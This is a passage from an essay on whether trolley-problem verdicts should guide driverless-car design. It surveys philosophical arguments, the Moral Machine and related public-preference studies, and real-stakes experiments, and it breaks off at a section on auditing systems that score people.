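Keeling's reply about risk is more ambitious. On the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, an agent evaluates an action by considering each situation it might be in:

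expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each situation × value of the action's outcome in that situation)

Keeling argues that calculating expected value requires first settling what is valuable, and that this question is the same whether or not the outcomes are certain. Trolley cases help answer that question but have no bearing on the probabilities of the outcomes.

Suppose someone considers killing a person ten times as bad as letting a person die. In the truck case with certain outcomes, they would tell the car to stay in its lane, because letting five people die counts as five and killing one counts as ten. Now suppose that staying in the lane has a 40% chance of letting all five passengers die, and that swerving would save them but has a 10% chance of killing the pedestrian. The expected harm is 5 × 0.4 = 2 for staying and 10 × 0.1 = 1 for swerving, so the car should swerve.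 The same values give a different verdict once the outcomes are uncertain. This supports Keeling's claim that values can carry over from simple cases, and shows why a designer shouldn't copy the verdicts.

The calculation works only if killing has a finite weight. Many people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge think he has a right not to be killed, however many lives his death would save. If that right has infinite weight, it forbids even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody, so nobody may drive. If it allows small risks, someone has to decide how small, and cases in which every death is certain don't help with that. The comparison with gases has a similar problem, because chemists can measure real gases to find out when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, while moral philosophers can only compare one judgment with another.

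Keeling concedes that one popular use of trolley cases fails. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a crash as input and return the permissible actions. Derek Leben's, for example, chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Keeling thinks that such algorithms assume knowledge the car won't have, such as how many people are involved, and don't fit the way engineers build these systems. He compares the mistake to assuming that utilitarians must calculate the results of everything they do. A utilitarian may think that people should follow simple rules or habits instead, because this leads to better results. Similarly, an account of what makes a crash decision right can inform the car's designers without being a set of instructions for the car.

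Himmelreich also objects that deciding how cars should behave is a political task. People disagree deeply about morality, so a society needs a compromise that everyone can accept, even if one philosopher's answer is correct. Keeling agrees that the public must accept the rules, but denies that acceptance is enough, because a society could agree on an immoral rule. Keeling's reply seems right, although it gives trolley cases a smaller role, as one source of arguments in a public debate. People who reject the verdicts about these cases can also reject the arguments based on them.

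### A paradox with two ways out

Keeling's defense depends on the verdicts being sound. Peter Königs, another philosopher who has written on trolleys and driverless cars, thinks that they probably aren't. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, a set of statements that each seem true but cannot all be true:

1. Sacrificing one person to save five is permissible in cases like Switch.
2. It is impermissible in cases like Footbridge.
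3. So the two kinds of case differ in what is permissible.
4. The two kinds of case do not differ in any morally relevant way.
5. If they do not differ in any morally relevant way, they cannot differ in what is permissible.
6. So they do not differ in what is permissible.

The third statement contradicts the sixth. Foot, Thomson and Kamm all tried to resolve the contradiction by rejecting the fourth, an approach Königs calls the optimistic solution. It requires philosophers to find the principle behind people's verdicts and then show that the principle is plausible in its own right. If the verdicts turned out to depend on the victim's hair color, for example, everyone would conclude that something was wrong with the verdicts, not that hair color matters morally.

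Königs agrees with Keeling that an optimistic solution would be useful for driverless cars. Designers still could not infer what a car should do from the verdict on a single trolley case, because real crashes differ from trolley cases in so many ways. But they could use the solution's principle, along with whatever else matters in traffic, and reject any proposed rule for cars that gave the wrong answer about trolleys.

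Decades of work have produced no principle that most philosophers accept. Königs also cites a finding by the psychologist Joshua Greene about a variant called Trapdoor, in which someone can pull a switch to drop the heavy man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. Most people think this is permissible, although most also think that pushing him is wrong.

That pattern is hard to justify. In both versions, someone deliberately uses the man's body to stop the trolley, so both are wrong under the doctrine of double effect. Both also fall on the same side of Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to help. Thomson's appeal to the victim's rights doesn't separate them either, since dropping a man through a trapdoor seems to violate his rights as much as pushing him does. The remaining difference is how the killer moves the victim, and few people would defend that as a moral principle.

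Königs therefore prefers the pessimistic solution, which is to stop trusting the verdicts in the first two statements. Without those verdicts there is no reason to accept the third statement, and the contradiction disappears. This solution works even if nobody knows what produced the verdicts, as long as it is unlikely to be anything that matters. If people judge badly when they imagine sacrificing one person to a trolley, they probably also judge badly when they imagine sacrificing one to a car. Königs concludes that verdicts on imagined crashes, including the millions that the Moral Machine collected, deserve little weight.

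He has more confidence in general judgments, such as that killing a few people is better than killing many, and that killing someone is worse than injuring them. Slightly more controversially, drivers should not shift the risks of driving onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen less dangerous ways to travel. It also seems worse to kill someone outside the traffic, such as a customer at a sidewalk café, than someone who has chosen to take part in it. This last idea comes from Hübner and White's *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018). According to Nyholm, they developed it from the early trolley papers by Foot and Thomson.

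One objection Königs considers is that the trouble may lie in how simple the trolley cases are, in which case people might judge realistic crashes well. He answers that nobody has shown simplicity to be the cause, and that researchers who ask about crashes tend to simplify them anyway. He adds that the missing details would not help, because they involve probabilities, which people are notoriously bad at reasoning about. He admits that people's judgments about crashes could still turn out to be reliable, but thinks that anyone who relies on them now has to show that they are.

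The other objection is that general judgments may just be summaries of many verdicts about particular cases. People might believe that hair color is irrelevant because it has never seemed to matter in any particular case. Distrusting the verdicts would then mean distrusting the general judgments too. Königs replies that verdicts on trolleys and crashes could be only a tiny fraction of those summarized, so errors in them would have little effect on the general judgments. He adds that the general judgments cannot simply be summaries of the trolley verdicts, because the two conflict.

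These replies are reasonable, but the pessimistic solution has two other weaknesses. First, Trapdoor shows that something is wrong with at least one verdict, but not that all of them are unreliable. Greene discards the verdict on Footbridge and keeps the one on Switch, while someone else might discard the verdict on Trapdoor because they think a lever makes killing feel too easy. Second, Königs's best reason for rejecting all the verdicts is the long failure to find a principle, which might instead mean that the correct principle is complicated.

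The general judgments also conflict. In the truck case, killing one person is better than letting five die if only the numbers count, but other judgments on Königs's list favor protecting the pedestrian, because he is on the sidewalk and the passengers chose to travel by car. Königs accepts that applying such principles takes skill and judgment. But deciding which principle should prevail in a particular crash is hard to distinguish from giving a verdict on that case, so designers who follow his advice may still depend on case verdicts. They could, however, refuse to treat any single verdict as decisive, and be especially suspicious of one that changes with a detail nobody would defend as relevant.

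### Choosing how to train a car

Basl and Behrends think both sides have misunderstood what designers choose. In a trolley case, someone chooses an act. Driverless cars rely heavily on machine learning, at least to recognize their surroundings, so their engineers choose training examples and which outputs to reward. The resulting system will do something in every situation, including those the examples left out. Basl and Behrends compare this to training a dog, since a trainer can reward a dog for sitting but cannot rewire its brain.

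They imagine two programmers who disagree about how to train a car. One wants to devote half of the training data to accidents in which harm is unavoidable, because it is so important that the car does the right thing in them. The other wants to leave these accidents out because they are rare, and preparing for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or even cause it to get into them more often.

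Suppose that, without training for dilemmas, a fleet of cars would cause 100 deaths in ordinary driving and 2 in forced choices. The training would prevent 1 of the 2 deaths in forced choices but raise deaths in ordinary driving from 100 to 102.

| Expected deaths | Without dilemma training | With dilemma training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 100 | 102 |
| Forced choices | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 102 | 103 |

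The cars with dilemma training behave better in every dilemma but kill one more person overall. The training would be worthwhile only if it raised deaths in ordinary driving by less than 1%.

Now suppose both programmers accept the usual verdict on Switch and conclude from it that they should save as many lives as possible. They should then leave out the dilemma training. Their car may occasionally hit five people when it could have hit one, but Basl and Behrends would say the team has applied the lesson of the trolley case correctly. The principle applies to the decision the programmers face, which covers all of the car's driving.

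I think this is the strongest objection to programming cars to follow verdicts about trolley cases, because it holds even if every verdict is right and no difference between trolleys and cars matters.

How often it applies depends on engineering. If a team can add a rule for forced choices without affecting the rest of the system, the 2% loss might disappear. But the software would still have to recognize a forced choice, which is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 emergencies is a real forced choice, and that the software detects all of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. For every real forced choice, the car will treat a collision as inevitable in about 100 emergencies where it could have avoided everyone. If the rule then tells it to steer toward the smaller group, it may kill people who were never in danger.

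A count of total deaths also doesn't show who died. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system can reduce the total number of crashes while shifting harm from people in cars to more vulnerable road users. If most of the 102 deaths without dilemma training were pedestrians and most of the 103 with it were passengers, the lower total would not show which system was better. Comparing them would require a principle for distributing risk fairly, and Königs's judgment about cyclists and pedestrians is one candidate.

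Hübner and White stress that a team that leaves dilemmas out of the training has still made a choice about them. The programmers could at least test the trained car in simulated dilemmas to see what it does. They might find an unintended pattern, such as steering away from large vehicles and toward pedestrians.

A simpler policy would be to always brake. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tires grip the road and how little the car can know about what would happen. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, also recommends braking by default until cars can reliably estimate the risks of swerving. He is responding to a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who defend simplified cases as a way to isolate a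 moral question. Hölzer notes that they largely set probabilities aside when defending these cases, but insist that probabilities matter when advising regulators.

If Davnall is right, designers have little reason to train cars to choose between victims. But always braking is still an answer to the trolley problem, because the car stays on its course even if five people are ahead and only one is to the side. Thomson eventually reached the same answer about the bystander.

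### Cyclists, crosswalks and the charge of distraction

Some critics think the whole debate distracts from more important questions. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith complained that the question journalists, regulators and academics asked him most often was whom a car should kill. One influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to fully automated vehicles. Smith thought the fundamental question was how safe these cars must be before companies may sell them. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, so waiting too long could lead to avoidable deaths, but so could selling the cars too early.

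The driverless-car executive Karl Iagnemma goes further in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, arguing that a trolley-style crash requires an unlikely combination of circumstances. The driver must see the collision coming, have exactly one other path, which also leads to a death, and still have time to take it. A driverless car should be in this position even less often, because its sensors cover every direction and it cannot be drunk. Iagnemma worries that talk of trolleys could make the public think that such cars target certain people, and so delay a technology that would save lives. The piece offers no evidence that this has happened, and a car company has an obvious interest in changing the subject. Himmelreich, who has no such obvious interest, also calls extreme situations a distraction and thinks the hard questions arise in everyday traffic.

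One such question is how much room to leave when passing a cyclist. Passing close puts the cyclist at risk. Moving further out puts the car's passengers at risk by bringing them nearer to oncoming traffic, and waiting behind the bicycle slows everyone down. Human drivers judge this by feel, and each of them affects only a few cyclists. A driverless car needs a more precise policy, which applies to the entire fleet. Suppose that a company's cars pass cyclists 500 million times a year, and that leaving slightly less room causes one extra death per 100 million passes. The change would cause five extra deaths a year, even though no single crash would look like a dilemma.

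Everyday driving also raises the problem of biased data. Instead of writing rules for crosswalks, a company could train its cars on how human drivers behave there. But human drivers tend to discriminate by age, race and income when deciding whether to yield, so the cars might learn to do the same. American law could make this worse, because courts base damages partly on the income a victim's family has lost. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to have their cars drive more carefully in rich neighborhoods than in poor ones.

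Defenders of the trolley comparison can question whether dilemmas are rare enough to ignore. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* reports a calculation by Samuel Schwartz, which starts from an estimated 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year. If a trolley case occurred once in 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such cases will never happen, but the rate is hypothetical. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so even if each of those cases killed one person, they would account for less than 0.1% of the deaths.

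A deeper objection is that dilemmas direct attention to the wrong moment. Nyholm retells a story about the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one. She thought the only proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats. For driverless cars, the equivalent question is why the car was going too fast to stop. Smith similarly recommends that cars drive carefully enough for most dilemmas never to arise.

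Nyholm, one of the first to criticize the comparison, now thinks it is bound to be at least indirectly useful. By listing what trolley cases leave out, philosophers worked out which issues matter most for real cars, including risk and legal responsibility. That is true, but it's a weak defense, since people can learn something from almost any misleading comparison by finding out what is wrong with it. It is easier to accept Nyholm's practical advice that researchers should use several methods and that those who dislike trolley cases can leave them to others.

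The best defense of using these imagined cases is that the same conflicts of interest exist in ordinary traffic, where they are harder to notice. Nyholm reports that at the 2016 Paris auto show, an interviewer asked Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes how the company's driverless cars would respond in accidents. He said they would always put the people in the car first. After a public outcry, he said his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had made no such decision. A car with that priority might never meet a runaway truck, but it would pass cyclists every day, and it would leave them less room whenever doing so made its passengers slightly safer.

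## Surveys and experiments on what people choose

The outcry over von Hugo's remark suggests that the public objects to cars that put their passengers first. In an earlier study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that most people they surveyed thought a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that wouldn't.

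### Approving of one car and buying another

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015, each with 182 to 451 participants from the United States, paid 25 cents apiece. In the first, 76% said that it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (always put the passenger first) to 100 (keep casualties as low as possible), the median answer was 85 for how manufacturers should program such cars and 70 for how participants expected manufacturers to program them.

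Only 23% of participants approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. Approval fell somewhat when participants imagined a family member in the car with them, but on average they still rated the sacrifice above the middle of the scale.

They answered very differently when asked about buying a car. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, even if it has to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

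Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted not to. Fewer people would die if every car minimized deaths, yet each buyer is safer in a car that protects its passengers instead. Governments often solve such problems by law, such as by requiring vaccinations before children start school. But participants mostly opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers, and their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

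The law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose that driverless cars would cut a country's road deaths from 30,000 a year to 3,000, and that requiring them to minimize deaths in forced choices would save another 30 people a year. If the law put buyers off and delayed the switch to driverless cars by one year, 27,000 more people would die, and the law would take 900 years to prevent that many deaths.

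The gap between approving of a car and being willing to buy it appeared in more than one survey and is too large to be due to chance, but the buying figures are a weak guide to sales. Participants saw no car or price, and the researchers had just asked them to imagine dying in the car. Even the protective car scored only 50 on willingness to buy, so some of the reluctance probably concerned driverless cars in general. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the figures reflect public feeling about a very new issue and may not last.

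### Forty million decisions

In June 2016 a group that included the same three researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors drawings of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Visitors compare two possible outcomes and click on the one they think is better. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

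The website varied nine factors. Six concerned the potential victims: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether the car had to swerve to spare it. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of the first six factors, and one was entirely random. The software set the last three factors at random in every dilemma.

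Randomizing makes it possible to separate the factors. Over millions of dilemmas, the younger group is in the car as often as the older one, and breaks the law as often. If users still spare the younger group more often, the reason must be age. Awad and colleagues measured each factor's effect as a difference between two probabilities, averaged over all the other factors:

effect of age = probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the old

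The difference between how often users spared the young and how often they spared the old was 0.49. Since one group always survives, users must have spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users most often spared a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They also tended to spare people crossing legally, people of high status, fit people and women. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Almost half a million users answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

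An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. Every user might have spared the young three times out of four, or 49% of users might always have spared the young while the other 51% ignored age. Users who ignored age would spare the young half the time by chance, so the total would again be about 75% (49% plus half of 51%). An effect of 0.49 is therefore compatible with a majority who think that age should not count.

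Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They calculated the nine effects for each country, put them on a common scale, and used an algorithm to group the countries with the most similar results. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French ties.

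Compared with users in the other clusters, users in the Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and users in the Southern countries had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit. Users in countries with more economic inequality made a bigger distinction between high-status and low-status characters, and users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

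The 40 million decisions came from visitors to a popular website, who are not a random sample of humanity. A sample this large makes chance error very small (the standard error for the age effect is 0.0008), but it doesn't correct for the absence of people who never visited. Awad and colleagues accept this, and describe their sample as close to the tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars early. They are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble known cultural groupings. This resemblance is good evidence that users weren't clicking at random, but weaker evidence that they answered as their offline neighbors would have, since internet users in Japan and Brazil could differ from each other in the expected ways and both be unlike the rest of their countries.

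The drawings also show users exactly who everyone is and who will die, a certainty that Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. If a real car could tell which of two pedestrians was younger only 80% of the time, following a rule to spare the younger one would kill that person in a fifth of cases. Always choosing to save the child doesn't show whether a user would accept such a rule.

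### Offering a third answer

Users of the Moral Machine cannot say that a car should ignore whether people are male or female. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the results depended on this. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations, and asked about one factor at a time. Half had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally.

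Participants given two options answered much as the Moral Machine's users had, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. Among those given three options, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made users choose between Black and white pedestrians, the answers might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would infer that the public wants racist cars.

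In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that it could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had run a second survey with a less flattering third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first survey. It was still 92.6% for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

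The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant that the factor should not matter at all. More than 585,000 people set the sliders.

| Factor | Forced choices on the Moral Machine | Most common slider setting | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first survey |
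|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Strongly for humans | Favors humans | Not asked |
| More or fewer lives | Strongly for more | Favors more lives | Save more lives |
| Young or old | Strongly for the young | Favors the young | Treat equally |
| Crossing legally or not | Strongly for the lawful | Favors the lawful | Treat equally |
| High or low status | For high status | Equal | Treat equally |
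| Fit or unfit | Weakly for the fit | Equal | Treat equally |
| Women or men | Weakly for women | Equal | Treat equally |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Weakly for pedestrians | Equal | Treat equally |
| Staying on course or swerving | Weakly for staying | Equal | Treat equally |

The sliders may also have biased the answers, because they started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the decisions just made, rather than at the midpoint. A user who had mostly saved children, for example, saw the age slider already set towards the young. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but people who adjust a number tend to stay close to where it began.

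Even so, the methods give similar results for several factors. Most people want the car to save the larger number, and few want it to weigh gender, fitness or status when they can say that it shouldn't. The results differ for age, and differences between the samples cannot explain why. If 80% of the Moral Machine's users had ignored age, the effect of age could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. Bigman and Gray also found the strong preference for the young among their own participants when they offered only two options. Many people apparently would rather not choose, but save the child if they must.

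### What equal treatment would require

A programmer who accepts that the car should treat people equally still has to decide which rule to write. Suppose that a woman is in the car's path and the only way to save her is to swerve into a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the car could choose at random, alternate from one crash to the next, or stay on course and kill the woman because she is already in its path. All three rules are impartial because they ignore gender, but only the random choice gives both people the same chance of surviving this crash.

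Paulo and colleagues gave participants dilemmas about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each dilemma appeared in three versions, with randomness, alternation or inaction as the impartial option. Most participants preferred to be impartial, and inaction was the most attractive way to do so. This fits the weak preference for staying on course among Moral Machine participants, because even a weak preference can decide a case where people think nothing else should count. It also resembles Davnall and Hölzer's advice to brake in a straight line, although their reasons concern tires and sensors.

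Inaction is a poor rule by itself, however. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car heading for a mother and her child. If it stays on course, as the rule requires, both die. If it swerves left, only the child dies, and if it swerves right, only the mother dies. A revised rule could exclude the option with the most deaths and then choose at random between the other two, but this again makes the number of deaths decisive. The deaths in these dilemmas are also certain. If one option carries a 30% risk to each of two people and the other a 50% risk to one person, it isn't obvious which the rule should exclude. The first has more expected deaths, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the second exposes one person to a higher risk than either of the two would face.

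### Learning a voting rule from the answers

If people disagree and philosophers cannot settle the matter, a car might hold something like a vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from about 18 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million people. It has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
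2. Use them to learn a model of that voter's preferences, which can then predict the voter's choice in crashes the voter never saw.
3. Combine all the voters' models into one.
4. When a real dilemma occurs, use the combined model to work out how the public would vote on the available options, and choose the winner.

The model describes each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their age, gender and health. It gives each feature a weight and adds the weighted features up to get a score for the outcome. The scores of two outcomes determine how likely a voter is to prefer one to the other:

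probability of preferring A to B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and moves closer to 0% or 100% as the difference grows. For models of this kind, Noothigattu and colleagues proved that every common voting rule would accept the outcome with the highest score. The car therefore only has to calculate the scores, without simulating an election, and nobody needs to decide which voting rule is fairest.

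This turns the Moral Machine's answers into training data. Each decision is an example, its features describe the two groups, and its label is the outcome the voter clicked on. The voters' preferences about age, status or body size become weights in the car's software.

As at the hiring firm, the model can exaggerate a slight bias in its data. Suppose two pedestrians, an executive and a homeless person, differ only in status, and this difference raises the executive's score by 0.05. The formula then predicts that 52% of voters would save the executive and 48% the homeless person. But the car always saves the person with the higher score, so it hits the homeless person every time.

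The choices of the Moral Machine's users are also a poor measure of what they want. On the sliders, the users most often said that status should make no difference, although their choices had favored people of high status. A system that learned only from those choices would favor such people too. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may reflect an implicit bias, and that the users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

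Noothigattu and colleagues would let the vote decide only when the law does not, so a ban on weighing personal features, like the one in Germany's ethics guidelines, would override the vote. The designers could also remove status from the model. This should work better than removing sex did at the hiring firm, because the Moral Machine assigned many features at random, which leaves fewer proxies in the data. But the votes cannot settle which preferences to remove. If the designers keep the preference for saving more lives and remove the one for saving executives, they are relying on their own moral judgment.

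Noothigattu and colleagues take from Conitzer and colleagues the argument that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. Mistakes will cancel out if people err in opposite directions, but a prejudice that most voters share will remain however many people vote.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes its title from the danger to minorities. Suppose that 60% of voters give status a weight of +1 and 40% give it a weight of −1 because they would rather protect the poor. If designers average the voters' models, the weight is 0.2, and the majority wins every dispute in which only status is at issue. Picking one voter at random to decide each crash would let the minority win 40% of the time, but two identical crashes could end differently.

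### Shocking one mouse to spare five

All these surveys measure stated preferences, meaning what people say they or a car should do. Revealed preferences, which people show by their actual choices, are harder to study because researchers can't ethically put people's lives at risk. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer to measuring them by having people make choices about harm to mice.

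The researchers recruited 208 students, who first answered ten hypothetical dilemmas online, rating how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them faced a real decision in the laboratory. Each student saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, so nothing happened when the time was up. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

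Of the students who faced real mice, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of those who only imagined the mice said they would not press it. Students were thus more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when they believed the harm was real. Bostyn and colleagues also found that answers to the ten online dilemmas predicted what students said they would do to imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what students did to real ones. Students who had been more willing to sacrifice one person in the online dilemmas did report less doubt and discomfort about their decision in the laboratory.

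Many of the students suspected a trick. On average, they estimated a 55% chance that no shocks would follow, so the real dilemma may have been partly hypothetical for some of them too. Bostyn and colleagues reply that suspicion did not affect the results, and that nearly all the students felt uncomfortable, including most of the few who were certain the shocks were fake.

The conclusion that what people say does not predict what they do drew four published comments. Evans and Brandt (2019) identified a statistical error. Finding a significant link in one group but not in another does not show that the links differ, because the second may have narrowly missed significance. Researchers have to compare the two links directly. Evans and Brandt did this and found no significant difference, but the study was so small that it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized one.

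Timing could also explain part of the contrast. The students with imaginary mice answered that question straight after the ten dilemmas, when they could remember their answers and stay consistent with them. The students with real mice made their choice at least a week after the dilemmas, so they may have forgotten their answers.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the data. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal to make it, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, since the real decision was a choice between the two. They found a weak link between this difference and behavior, on the edge of statistical significance. They also argued that trolley cases are meant to show how moral thinking works in everyone, not to predict behavior. Psychologists use the contrast between Switch and Footbridge much as they use optical illusions to study vision, and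 an illusion can be useful without predicting who needs glasses. This is a good defense of trolley research in psychology, but it doesn't support using the answers to forecast what people will accept from cars.

The other two comments were less critical of the findings. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that hypothetical cases are worth studying even if they don't predict how people act, partly because people judge others who face such decisions. Colman, Gold and Pulford cited their own earlier experiments, in which participants made real decisions about which children would lose donated meals.

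In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study could not settle whether hypothetical answers predict real behavior less well than they predict other hypothetical answers, but maintained that such answers have little predictive value. Evans and Brandt's own analysis confirmed the difference between 16% and 34%.

### Virtual roads and real money

Virtual reality lets researchers simulate fatal crashes without hurting anyone. According to Bostyn and colleagues, a 2016 experiment by Francis and colleagues suggested that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than on paper. The result with mice was in the same direction. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a virtual car, and, as the title indicates, their decisions mostly fitted the principle of doing the least harm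 overall.

The subtitle presents these results as guidelines for automated vehicles, but what people choose does not by itself show what the vehicles should do. A driver with a second to react is in the position of the bystander in the trolley problem, whereas engineers have time to decide in advance. Human drivers also discriminate when deciding whether to yield at crosswalks, and no one proposes that automated vehicles should do the same.

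In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with money. Each of the 301 participants saw pictures of a trolley heading for bags that stood for other participants' one-dollar bonuses. They could let it destroy the bags on the main track or pull a lever and destroy those on the side track. The number of bags varied across 15 versions, and Dickinson selected one version at random to count for real payments. Four or five years earlier, all the participants had answered ordinary trolley questions about deaths.

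Those earlier answers predicted the new choices, even after such a long gap. People who had consistently minimized deaths were more likely to minimize the number of lost bonuses. The link was weaker for people who had pulled the lever when it did more harm than good.

With a dollar at stake, though, few people will think that pulling the lever violates anyone's rights, so the game may mostly measure whether people are willing to decide by comparing numbers. In fact, the most reliable predictor among personal characteristics was cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. Dickinson also calls it an immoral omission to do nothing when five bonuses are on the main track and one is on the side track, but accepts that there is a moral argument for doing nothing in the classic case with the same numbers of people.

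### Shocking one person to spare two

Bostyn and other researchers later replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, they put 794 participants in a room with three people who worked with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe electric shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that redirecting it meant walking up to that person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder.

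The participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks before, and this time their answers predicted what they did. The published summary calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "very modest." Both descriptions imply some connection, whereas the experiment with mice had suggested there might be none. The researchers varied how close the participants had to get to the person they shocked in one part of the study, and the gender of the potential victims in another, but neither change significantly affected the choices.

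After watching the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that a participant's first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds of them repeating their choice. If 79% of participants chose the more popular option in each round, and their two choices were unrelated, about a third would still switch.

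Their reasons went beyond counting victims or refusing to do harm. Some said that two people in pain at least have each other, while the third was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate to avoid being responsible for it. One participant deliberately did the opposite of the first decision.

Someone who switches for that reason is using the alternation rule, one of Paulo and colleagues' impartial options. The Moral Machine could not have detected this, because each of its crashes involves new people with no history. The company behind a fleet of driverless cars is more like the participant in the second round. If its software always protects passengers at the expense of cyclists, it puts the same group at risk every year.

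## Audits of systems that score and select people

Finding out whether a system repeatedly disadvantages the same group requires an audit, in which someone collects many decisions and compares how they treat different people. Auditors of software that scores or selects people mostly use two designs.

In a paired audit, the researcher gives the system two versions of the same case that differ only in a detail signaling the person's group, usually the name. If the answers consistently differ, that detail must be the cause. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to a 2004 experiment on human employers, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

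In an error comparison, the researcher collects real decisions, finds out what happened afterwards and checks whether the system was wrong more often about one group. ProPublica did this with COMPAS.

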